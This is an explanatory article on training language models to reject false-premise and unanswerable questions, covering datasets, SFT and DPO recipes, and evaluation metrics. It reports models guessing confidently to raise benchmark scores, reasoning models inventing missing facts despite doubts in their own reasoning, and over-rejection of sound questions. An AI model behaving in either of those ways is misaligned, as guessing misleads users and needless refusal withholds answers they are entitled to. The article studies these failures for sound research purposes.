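# Fine-tuning language models to reject unanswerable and misleading questions: supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation

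## What are unanswerable and misleading questions, and why do language models answer them?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that write text piece by piece. Some of the questions people ask these chatbots are unanswerable, meaning that they have no correct direct answer, because they rest on a false assumption, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or concern something nobody knows. Models often answer these questions anyway, as fluently as they answer sound ones, and so produce hallucinations, which are statements of fact that are false or made up.

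Developers can train a model to reject such questions, which means saying that they can't be answered as asked and, ideally, explaining why. The model usually learns first from example responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then from pairs of better and worse responses (preference optimisation).

### Kinds of question and the replies they call for

The question "Who won the marathon at the 1916 Olympics?" has a false premise. The organisers cancelled the 1916 Games because of the First World War, so there was no marathon. A good reply corrects the premise. "I don't know" would be a poor reply because the user would still believe that someone won.

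"What is the capital of Velmoria?" has an unverifiable premise, because the country is invented. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a model on ordinary factual questions about made-up countries. Countries are an easy case, since all the real ones appear many times in a model's training data. An unfamiliar chemist or technical term is harder, because it may be invented or merely obscure, and the model cannot distinguish the two. A careful reply therefore states that the name is unfamiliar, without denying that the person or term exists, and perhaps includes a question about where the user came across it.

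Other questions lack information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out, so the model should ask for it.

Nobody can answer some questions, such as how many people will be alive in the year 3000, even with more details from the user. "I don't know" is a fair reply to these questions, but "nobody knows" is better.

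Finally, a question can have an answer that the model hasn't learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The question is answerable, so "I don't know" is the right reply only from a model that lacks the fact, and is a false rejection from a model that has it. The correct label for such a question therefore depends on the model, whereas the label for the 1916 marathon question is the same for every model.

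A misleading question is worded so that a false or unverifiable premise is easy to accept. People write them without meaning to. About one in four questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, rests on a false premise. Wagner ran five open models, of 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 500 of these and 500 sound questions from the same forum. He tested whether the models' confidence in their own answers could separate the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Having a model decline to answer whenever its confidence is low might therefore stop it guessing at facts such as birthdays, but it would do almost nothing about questions with false premises, which these models answered about as confidently as sound ones.

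Researchers often use "abstention" for any response that holds back from a direct answer, including an admission of ignorance, a caveat or a partial answer. Besides the cases above, Kirichenko and colleagues say that abstention is called for on subjective questions and on "stale" ones, whose answers may have changed since the model was trained.

Rejecting an unanswerable or misleading question is different from a safety refusal. When a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, an answer exists and the model withholds it because of a policy. The question about the 1916 marathon has no answer to withhold. The two kinds of response can look alike ("I can't help with that"), but they come from different training data, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

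### The training stages

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, learning to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not consistently answer questions helpfully.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example questions with good responses and train the model further on them until it tends to produce similar responses. A base model learns to respond like an assistant at this stage.

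Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question. The developer labels the better response "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". These labels can be confusing here, because the rejected response is often the one that fails to reject the question. The most common method in this field is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one without training a separate model to score responses. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code, where a program rewards the model's correct attempts.

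Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers with modest budgets often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each of several selected weight matrices (the large grids of numbers that make up most of the model). The product of each pair has the same shape as the frozen matrix, so the model can add the two together. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a thin pair of width 16 holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. LoRA is a way of carrying out the training, so it works in both the SFT and DPO stages.

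### Why models answer anyway

Part of the problem starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, so where a model can't make that distinction, it must also generate errors. They also show that the error rate in generated text is at least roughly twice the error rate in classification. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true ones from false ones unless it has seen them often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

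That result applies only to base models. Later training could in principle remove the problem, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. But two features of that training work against this.

One possible reason is the make-up of ordinary SFT data. Developers collect questions in order to show the model good answers, so the model trains on thousands of questions followed by answers and hardly any followed by objections. This explanation is probably partly right, but the direct evidence is mixed. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model on answerable mathematics problems only, once with about 9,500 worked solutions and once with about 80,000, and tested both versions on AbstentionBench. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, the version trained on more examples abstained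 on 46.9% of the questions that called for it, and the other on 50.7%. When the prompt explicitly allowed abstention, the version trained on more examples abstained more often, at 58.8% against 56.0%. If answer-only examples taught models to answer everything, more of them should have lowered the abstention rate under both prompts. Mathematics solutions are also a narrow kind of SFT data, so a general collection might do more or less harm.

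The other feature is scoring, for which the argument is more rigorous. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model doesn't know Kalai's birthday, guessing a random date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score, however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a passable response that contains hallucinations. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher on nearly every leaderboard than an otherwise identical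 model that admits uncertainty, and developers who tune their models to climb leaderboards will tend to end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would give a confidence level *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. If a model answers with 90% confidence, its expected gain from being right is 0.9 points and its expected loss from being wrong is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so it scores zero on average, the same as for "I don't know". It should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 90%. The random birthday guess would now lose almost nine points on average. Kalai and colleagues want these rules in the mainstream benchmarks because they expect another specialised hallucination test to have little influence alongside dozens of tests that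 reward guessing.

The argument is supported by a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but not by an experiment showing that changing the scoring changes the model. It also fits the birthday question better than the 1916 marathon question, because a lucky guess can't be correct when the question has a false premise. The more likely problem with false-premise questions is that ordinary benchmarks contain almost none of them, so checking a premise doesn't improve a model's score.

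Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. Li and colleagues' mathematics training gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.2 for a properly formatted one, and nothing for saying that a problem has no solution. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and gave definite final answers even where their written reasoning expressed doubt.

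Ignorance can't fully explain why models answer these questions. *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that models handle unanswerable questions inconsistently even when they have the relevant facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem has no solution but fail to say so, an example of what researchers call the know-act gap.

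### Measuring rejection and false rejection

Suppose a tester puts 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions to a model, with these results:

| | Model rejects | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 unanswerable questions | 80 | 20 |
| 100 answerable questions | 15 | 85 |

The model rejects 80% of the unanswerable questions (its recall) and wrongly rejects 15% of the answerable ones (its false rejection rate). Of its 95 rejections, 80 are correct, so its precision is 84%.

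Recall is almost useless on its own. A model that replied "that question has no answer" to everything would catch all 100 unanswerable questions, for a recall of 100%, but its false rejection rate would also be 100% and its precision 50%. Many papers therefore report F1, an average of precision and recall that is closer to the lower of the two. The model in the table has an F1 of 82%. The model that rejects everything still gets 67%, which is far too high for a model that can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

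Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of questions. If the same model receives 1,000 answerable questions with the 100 unanswerable ones, which is probably closer to daily use, it makes 80 correct rejections and 150 false ones. Its precision falls to 35%, although its behaviour has not changed. The false rejection rate stays at 15% in both cases, so it is the safer figure for comparing studies.

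Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested had high precision. That is reasonable for models with no special training in rejection, but it would be a mistake for models with such training, which might cause over-rejection. Over-rejection can easily happen even without training. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises before answering, it contested sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges.

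These measures also depend on how rejections are identified. AbstentionBench uses another language model to label whether each response abstains, and these labels agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The label is only a yes or no, so a model that rejects a question for a bad reason can still get credit.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an older benchmark, shows the reject-everything problem in another form. It tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Most of the questions are answerable, though a few have false premises, such as the one about which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false,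 so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. The best GPT-3 set-up was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark, often in a multiple-choice version, to check whether training on one sort of question improves truthfulness in general.

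### How the models of 2026 do

Models have improved quickly on answerable questions whose answers they may not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with roughly the scoring that Kalai and colleagues call for. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The scale runs from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm behind it, reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the difference between the scores.

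The leading models reach their net scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong, so when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 11% of such cases. By the same arithmetic, it was right on about 59% of questions, wrong on about 5%, and gave no full answer to the rest. Fable 5.1 would lead by a clear margin on an ordinary benchmark, which counts only right answers, but it comes third when wrong answers are penalised.

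Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is about the same.

Models differ much more in how they handle faulty premises. BullshitBench, described on Arena's model-comparison site, consists of 100 nonsense questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models judge whether each response clearly pushes back, partly objects or goes along with the nonsense. Across 88 configurations of models released up to about March 2026, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each reached 48%. Longer reasoning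 did not reliably help and worsened results in several model families, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' result from a year earlier. Arena concludes that developers can train models to spot nonsense, since size and reasoning explain so little of the difference.

The main weakness of this ranking is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would beat every model on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the winner and one of the three judges, and the judges agree only about 80% of the time. The list also predates Gemini 4, GPT-6 and the Claude 5 models.

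AbstentionBench mixes questions that models should answer with questions they should not. Its original results, for models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are out of date, but Li and colleagues used it in June 2026 to test smaller open models. Their best 32-billion-parameter version, which they had trained to compare good and bad reasoning, abstained unprompted on 51.6% of the questions that called for it, and 91% of its abstentions were correct.

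## How are the training questions and the chosen and rejected responses made?

Developers write very little of this training data by hand. They usually start from questions with known answers, test which ones the model can answer, and have a stronger model write faulty versions of the questions and suitable responses. Microsoft published an unusually clear recipe of this kind for its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, December 2024). Microsoft found that without this training data, Phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. For example, when asked who the 297th highest-ranked tennis player was, it made up a plausible answer.

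### The Phi-4 recipe

The researchers take trivia questions, for instance from the public collection TriviaQA, and ask Phi-4 each one several times to estimate how often it answers correctly. They need this estimate because the right label for a question like the one about Kalai's birthday depends on the model.

For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a correct answer, a refusal (an admission of ignorance), a "bogus" variant of the question that should be impossible to answer, and a refusal of that variant.

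In Microsoft's example, the original question is "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" The instructions to GPT-4o suggest replacing the famous name with a random one, which gives "When did Edgar Greenwood cross the Atlantic Ocean?" The new question has to sound like serious trivia, country names must be real, and the new name must not be a play on the old one.

If Phi-4 usually answers the Earhart question correctly, the SFT data pair that question with the correct answer (she flew across alone in May 1932) and the Greenwood question with a refusal, such as "I don't know of an Edgar Greenwood who crossed the Atlantic." If Phi-4 usually gets the Earhart question wrong, the data pair both questions with refusals.

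The DPO pairs follow different rules. If Phi-4 sometimes answers a question correctly, the correct answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected. If it sometimes answers wrongly, the refusal is chosen and the wrong answer is rejected. Many questions meet both conditions and yield both pairs. The table applies these rules to ten attempts at a question, a number picked for illustration.

| Phi-4's record | SFT response | DPO pairs |
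| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 right | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal |
| 7 of 10 right | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal; refusal over wrong answer |
| 3 of 10 right | Refusal | Correct answer over refusal; refusal over wrong answer |
| 0 of 10 right | Refusal | Refusal over wrong answer |
| Bogus variant | Refusal | None stated |

When a question yields both pairs, they rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience's scoring does. On a question that Phi-4 gets right three times in ten, SFT trains the model to refuse, but DPO then trains it to prefer a correct answer to a refusal. That makes sense if the model can distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. But some of the three correct answers may be lucky guesses, and preferring those to a refusal rewards guessing.

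The bottom row matters most for unanswerable questions. The SFT rules explicitly name bogus questions but the DPO rules don't mention them, so it's unclear whether Phi-4 was also trained on them with DPO. Microsoft may well have applied the DPO rule "refusal over wrong answer" to them, since any date for Greenwood's crossing would be made up. The published data counts list 3,000 pairs of "unknown + safety data" in the first round of DPO and 43,842 in the second, about 1% and 5% of all pairs, but they don't separate the pairs about ignorance from the pairs about safety.

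The recipe also has a weakness, because its printed instructions include no check that the bogus questions are really impossible to answer. GPT-4o rates each question from 1 to 5, but only for being plausible and different from the original. The example about Edgar Greenwood may be answerable, since several men with that name have presumably lived and one of them may have crossed the Atlantic by liner. The other example in the instructions is worse because it asks how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel, which has an answer even if hardly anyone knows it.

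### Other ways to make a bad question

Building questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, gives more control. *KG-FPQ* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fact such as "John Lennon, place of death, New York City" and replaces the object with a wrong one, such as Liverpool, to produce "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" It contains about 178,000 questions made this way from part of Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. It was intended as a benchmark, but the method would work equally well for training data.

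How misleading a question is depends on the wrong object chosen. Liverpool is linked to Lennon in the graph and is a city, like New York, while the *Mona Lisa* is neither linked to him nor a city. Zhu and colleagues compared six kinds of replacement on ten models from 2023 and 2024, using yes-or-no questions. In the art domain, the models correctly answered "no" 70% of the time on average when the wrong object was close to the subject and of the right type, and 88% of the time when it was unrelated and of the wrong type. To train a model on hard cases, a developer should therefore choose wrong objects that are close to the subject and of the right type.

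Swapping words automatically can produce nonsensical questions, though. A fact about the comic *Daredevil* and its hero of the same name became "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" Zhu and colleagues removed facts of that type and corrected the open-ended questions by hand. Clumsy wording would do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because a model could learn to reject questions for their bad grammar. A swap may also leave the question's premise true. Lennon died in only one place, so any other place is wrong, but a film has many cast members, and a swapped-in actor may have been in it if the graph's cast list is incomplete.

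Another method is to invent a technical term. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, built a training set called HypoTermInstruct, which they used to fine-tune small Llama and Gemma models. Each faulty question combines a real term with an invented one. One example is how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux", where "publicity" is the real term and "information cascade flux" is the invented one. The developers instructed the model that wrote the questions to put the invented term near the end and not to make it the focus, so that readers are already thinking about the real subject when they reach the fake one. The set has 11,151 questions, including sound ones, built around 676 invented terms in 20 topics. The developers kept whole topics back for testing, and no term in the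 training questions appears in the test questions.

A developer can make a mathematics problem or puzzle unanswerable by inserting a contradiction. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnsolvableQA, a dataset built partly from problems in the AIME, an American competition for school students. The process starts with a problem that a DeepSeek reasoning model can solve. The model first generates a contradiction, either a condition that conflicts with the others or a step that breaks a basic mathematical rule. It then generates a new problem that contains the contradiction and matches the style of the original.

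A DeepSeek model also checks each problem. It first looks for the contradiction without seeing the plan. If it finds none, it judges the problem again with the plan, and the problem is kept if the verdict is now "unsolvable". This second check is rather lenient, because the plan shows where the contradiction is supposed to be and the model may just agree.

The puzzles in UnsolvableQA come with much better guarantees that they are unsolvable, because programs check them without relying on a model's judgement. In one puzzle, the player must make 24 from given numbers, and a program tries every possible expression to prove that none works. For mazes, the program puts an obstacle at a junction that every route passes through, then searches the maze to confirm that no route is left. Unfortunately, hardly any of the questions people ask a chatbot can be proved unanswerable in this way.

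These methods probably teach different skills. A model can reject the question about information cascade flux by detecting an unfamiliar phrase. In the question about Lennon and Liverpool, every name is famous, so the model has to recognise that the combination is wrong. Neither skill helps much with finding two contradictory conditions in a geometry problem. A training set built by one method may leave a model no better at rejecting the other kinds of question.

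### Showing that a premise can't be verified

FEVER, a widely used collection of claims checked against Wikipedia, labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. These labels also work for the premises of questions. The Lennon question has a false premise because the facts refute the claim that he died in Liverpool. The premise that Edgar Greenwood crossed the Atlantic is unverifiable because there isn't enough information to support or refute it.

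Claims are easier to check automatically when some record contradicts them. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a question into a relation between named things, fetches the closest fact from a knowledge graph, and flags the question if the two conflict. It would catch the Liverpool question but miss the Greenwood one, because a graph with no entry for Greenwood has no fact that contradicts the question.

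Developers usually show that something is unverifiable by searching for it and finding nothing. In *HypoTermQA* (2024), Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel had GPT-3.5 invent 1,000 terms and searched Google for each one in quotation marks. The searches found no results for 790 terms, so about a fifth were already in use somewhere. For HypoTermInstruct, they searched Google, Bing and Brave, tried different word orders and hyphens, and searched Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens of pretraining text. These checks cut a list of 909 terms to 676.

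Even the longer search is weak evidence. Search engines cover only part of the web, and much of what exists has never been online. As Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel acknowledge, a phrase can be meaningful even if nobody has written it down. A basketball coach could probably make sense of "turbo-jump dribble", one of their invented terms. People's names are even harder to check, because most people who have ever lived left no trace a search engine can find.

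Training requires only that this particular model has not learned about a thing, not proof that the thing doesn't exist. Searching pretraining text is therefore more relevant than searching today's web. However, Dolma is only a stand-in for the text used to train Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google have not published.

If a "fake" term turns out to be real, the effect of the training example depends on the model and on the wording of the response. If the model could already explain the term correctly, the example trains it to falsely reject questions it can answer. If it couldn't, "I'm not familiar with that" is still a good response, but "that doesn't exist" is false, and the example trains the model to say it.

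An invented term can also become real later. *HypoTermQA* used "Wolf" as an example of a language model that did not exist at the time of writing, alongside Platypus, which did. If someone later released a model called Wolf, a chatbot whose training text predates the release would still be right to say that it doesn't recognise the name. The old examples become a problem when a developer reuses them on a newer model that has read about Wolf. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel list this drift among the limitations of HypoTermInstruct, and Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about outdated knowledge graphs. Wording the chosen responses carefully and repeating the search before each reuse both reduce the problem.

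It is much easier to show that an answer is missing from a short text. Many chatbots answer from a document that a search system has fetched, so a question is unanswerable if that document doesn't contain the answer. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, make unanswerable questions from news articles of about 280 words. A language model first lists an article's claims. The researchers then blank out a third of the list at a time and ask the model to fill the gaps without seeing the article, so it invents plausible claims. After several rounds, they discard the claims that the article supports, turn each remaining claim into a question, and remove any question that the article answers.

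Human annotators checked 216 of the resulting questions, about half of them answerable, and found 95% of the labels correct. They could check the labels this way because each one applies only to the article, not to the whole web. For example, one question asks about the Minnesota Vikings' decision to pick Justin Jefferson in the first round of the 2020 draft. The Vikings did pick him, but the article doesn't discuss it, so the right response is that the article doesn't say.

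### Why the data need matched answerable questions

The Earhart question matches the Greenwood question word for word except for the name, so the model has to base its response on the name. Without sound questions like this one in the SFT data, the model could learn to refuse every question about who crossed an ocean.

For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018, paid workers wrote unanswerable questions that resembled the answerable ones about the same paragraph. ELOQ and HypoTermInstruct also include sound questions alongside the faulty ones, and UnsolvableQA has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable training problems. KG-FPQ has six false questions for every true one. That ratio is harmless in a benchmark, but in training it would make rejection the right response to six out of every seven questions.

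The clearest evidence that one-sided data can harm a model comes from an experiment with training data that contained only solvable problems. Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters on this data with reinforcement learning, and it still detected 71% of the unsolvable problems in the test. When they added a penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, detection fell to 4%. "Unsolvable" was never the correct answer during training, so the model could only be penalised for giving it. With unsolvable problems in the training data, detection was 76% under the same penalty. By the same logic, a model trained only on faulty questions would never be penalised for rejecting everything, although this experiment did not test that case.

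Models without such training also show signs of the trade-off. In the *HypoTermQA* tests, Microsoft's Orca 2 models were relatively good at spotting invented terms, but they also denied the existence of real ones more often. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel concluded that models tend to learn a pattern of refusal rather than truthfulness.

Matching the form of the questions is not quite enough, because trivia collections are full of famous people and a random replacement name is nearly always unfamiliar. A model trained on such pairs could learn to answer questions about famous people and refuse the rest, and might then refuse questions about a minor chemist whose work it knows. The remedy is probably to add answerable questions about obscure people, as long as the model knows the answers, and faulty questions that place famous people in false combinations.

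### What makes a chosen response good

Zhu and colleagues give a useful example, although they wrote it to train an automatic judge of answers, not a chatbot. The question asks why Walt Disney was a citizen of Nepal. The good answer corrects the false premise by stating that Disney was a citizen of the United States, not Nepal, and that there is no record of him holding Nepalese citizenship.

When the premise is unverifiable, the model has no true fact to put in its place, but it can still help with the rest of the question. For HypoTermInstruct, three large models wrote the responses. Their prompts defined the real term and marked the invented one as unknown, and the models had to explain the real term before admitting that they had no information about the other. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel kept a response only if it mentioned both terms, did not accept the invented one as real, and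 did not deny the real one. The last condition excludes responses that dismiss both the real term "publicity" and the invented term "information cascade flux" as unknown. Such responses reject the faulty premise, but they would also teach the model to deny things it knows.

Microsoft's aim for Phi-4's refusals is more modest. It instructs GPT-4o to imagine a language model that doesn't know the answer and to write what that model might say, which may include relevant information or simply admit ignorance. The instructions don't mention that the question may be faulty. This hardly matters for the question about Edgar Greenwood, because "I don't know of him" is a good response, but just admitting ignorance would be a poor response to the question about the 1916 Olympic marathon.

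A correction also has to rely on facts the model knows. If GPT-4o corrects a premise with a fact that the smaller model never learned, the smaller model may learn to produce confident corrections it can't support, which is another form of hallucination. Zhu and colleagues use a filter in their tests that would also suit training. They first ask the model the true version of the question, such as whether Lennon died in New York City, and ask the false versions only if it answers correctly. In training, a developer could use a correction as the target when the model answers the true version correctly and a plain admission of ignorance when it doesn't.

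### Where the rejected responses come from

A developer can have another model write the rejected response or sample it from the model being trained. For the Disney question, GPT-3.5 wrote the bad answer on request, in which Disney loved Nepal's landscapes and culture and sought citizenship there. Phi-4's wrong answers seem to come from its own attempts at the trivia questions, since GPT-4o's four outputs include no wrong answer.

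The advantage of sampled responses is that they are mistakes the model actually makes. If the model would never have written the story about Nepalese landscapes, using DPO to make that story less likely may have little effect on the stories it does write.

Mistakes written on request also seem easier to recognise. Zhu and colleagues trained a judge to decide whether an answer accepted a false premise. It was right on 99% of the answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the purpose, but on 93% of a human-labelled test set, which apparently contained real answers from the models under test. If a judge can separate the artificial answers so easily, a model in training presumably can too, and it may learn less from them.

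*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes DPO training that used an even cruder substitute, an empty string, as the rejected response to a trivia question. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer an answer to an empty response, but doesn't help it choose between guessing and admitting ignorance. In these experiments, DPO made the model's confidence a less reliable indicator of whether its answer was correct. The paper attributes this to DPO itself rather than the empty strings, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

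Sampling rejected responses from the model causes a problem when the chosen responses come from elsewhere. In Phi-4's pairs of a refusal over a wrong answer, GPT-4o writes the refusal and Phi-4 apparently supplies the wrong answer. The two differ in style as well as in honesty, so Phi-4 may partly learn to imitate GPT-4o's style. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two attempts to avoid this problem in training a small language model on safety refusals. The first paired refusals written by people, as the chosen responses, with the model's own responses. The second instructed the model to refuse and used its refusal as the chosen response. The developers adopted the second method. It should also work for faulty questions if developers tell the model that the premise is false, collect its response, and then remove the hint from the training example.

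Length can also reveal which response is the chosen one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that more factual responses tend to be shorter, because they leave out the false statements, and that DPO then teaches the model to write much shorter answers. It therefore uses only pairs whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%. That limit would be hard to meet when the chosen response is a one-line refusal and the rejected one is a three-paragraph hallucination, which is a reason to prefer chosen responses that explain the fault in the question and offer something true. Phi-4's DPO data avoid most of the problem by using only the first five tokens of each response.

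The rejected responses should include needless refusals as well as fabrications. Otherwise, the preference data would contain only pairs in which rejecting the question is the better response. *The Reasoning Trap*, a 2025 paper on models that call outside tools such as search engines, describes pairs in which admitting that a required tool is missing is preferred to inventing a result, and pairs in which using an available tool correctly is preferred to declining. In Phi-4's trivia data, a correct answer is likewise preferred to a refusal.

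Finally, developers have to check the sampled responses before labelling them. A model sometimes handles a faulty question well, and automatically labelling that response as rejected would train the model not to do so. For trivia questions, developers can check responses against an answer key. For faulty questions, they usually use another language model as a judge, and these judges make mistakes. Of the seven that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tried, the best agreed with human labels 97% of the time and the worst 82%.

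## What does supervised fine-tuning teach the model?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works one token at a time. At each position in an example response, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and training raises the probability of the token that the response has there. The number that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

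*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the question, and the sum covers the *N* tokens *y*ᵢ of the example response. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower its probability. The sum usually leaves out the question's tokens, as it does in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early method for teaching models to admit when they don't know an answer.

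### How little of the loss concerns the decision to object

Suppose the example response to the 1916 marathon question is 200 tokens long and begins "There was no marathon in 1916". Before training, the model is more likely to begin with "The winner was", and gives "There" a probability of 5%. The loss on that token is about 3.0. If the model gives each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 60%, their losses are about 0.51 each and 102 in total. The first token, which determines whether the model objects or answers, accounts for less than 3% of the loss. In a 10-token response with the same probabilities, it would account for 39%.

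The other 199 tokens do little to teach the model whether to object. During training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, not from its own output, so after the first token it is only continuing an objection already started. It could become very good at this and still rarely object when it generates its own answers.

This dilution slows learning but needn't prevent it, because the deciding tokens push the model the same way in thousands of examples, while the rest of the text varies. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of dilution in *Won't Get Fooled Again*. Their dataset, FalseQA, has 2,365 questions with obviously false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has, each paired with a sound question in nearly the same words. They trained models to write "tricky question" or "true question" before each response, and in some runs they gave those words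 a separate loss. With 256 training pairs, the separate loss raised accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of question from 57% to 68% for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and from 76% to 79% for one with 11 billion. With all 1,187 training pairs, it raised each model's accuracy by about four points.

### Does training add an ability or release one?

SFT might teach a model to detect bad premises, or it might only teach the model to point out those it can already detect. If the model can already detect them, a few hundred examples may be enough, and its own judgements can serve as training data. Otherwise, the same examples will teach it to object to things it can't assess.

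Models point out the fault in a question more often when asked to check it than when simply asked the question. This difference, called the know-act gap, is the main reason to think that models can do more than they show. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) measured it with FaultyScience, a collection of about 15,800 flawed science questions from around 100 university students. One question gives a classifier's accuracy on balanced data as 95%, its precision as 90% and its recall as 85%, and asks for its F1. The three figures can't all be right, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4 recognised this when asked whether the question was problematic, but when simply asked the question, it calculated an F1 of 0.874.

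Ahn and colleagues asked four models 1,000 of the questions in three ways. The table gives the percentage of questions in which each model recognised a fault.

| Model | Asked plainly | Told to mention any problem | Asked whether there is a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

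These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the levels are out of date. The bigger problem is that all 1,000 questions are faulty, so a model that called every question faulty would score 100% in the last column. Without results for sound questions, we can't tell how much of Qwen's 95% comes from recognising faults and how much from a tendency to find fault when prompted to look for it. Such a tendency is possible, since Wagner's model contested true premises as well as false ones when told to check them.

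One of the published examples suggests that the figures in the last column are too high. The question calls the folded rock layers where geologists look for oil "synclines", but oil usually collects in anticlines, which fold the other way. When asked to check, GPT-4 objected that the question was ungrammatical and incoherent. It didn't mention anticlines, yet Ahn and colleagues count this as a case where the model detected that the question was faulty.

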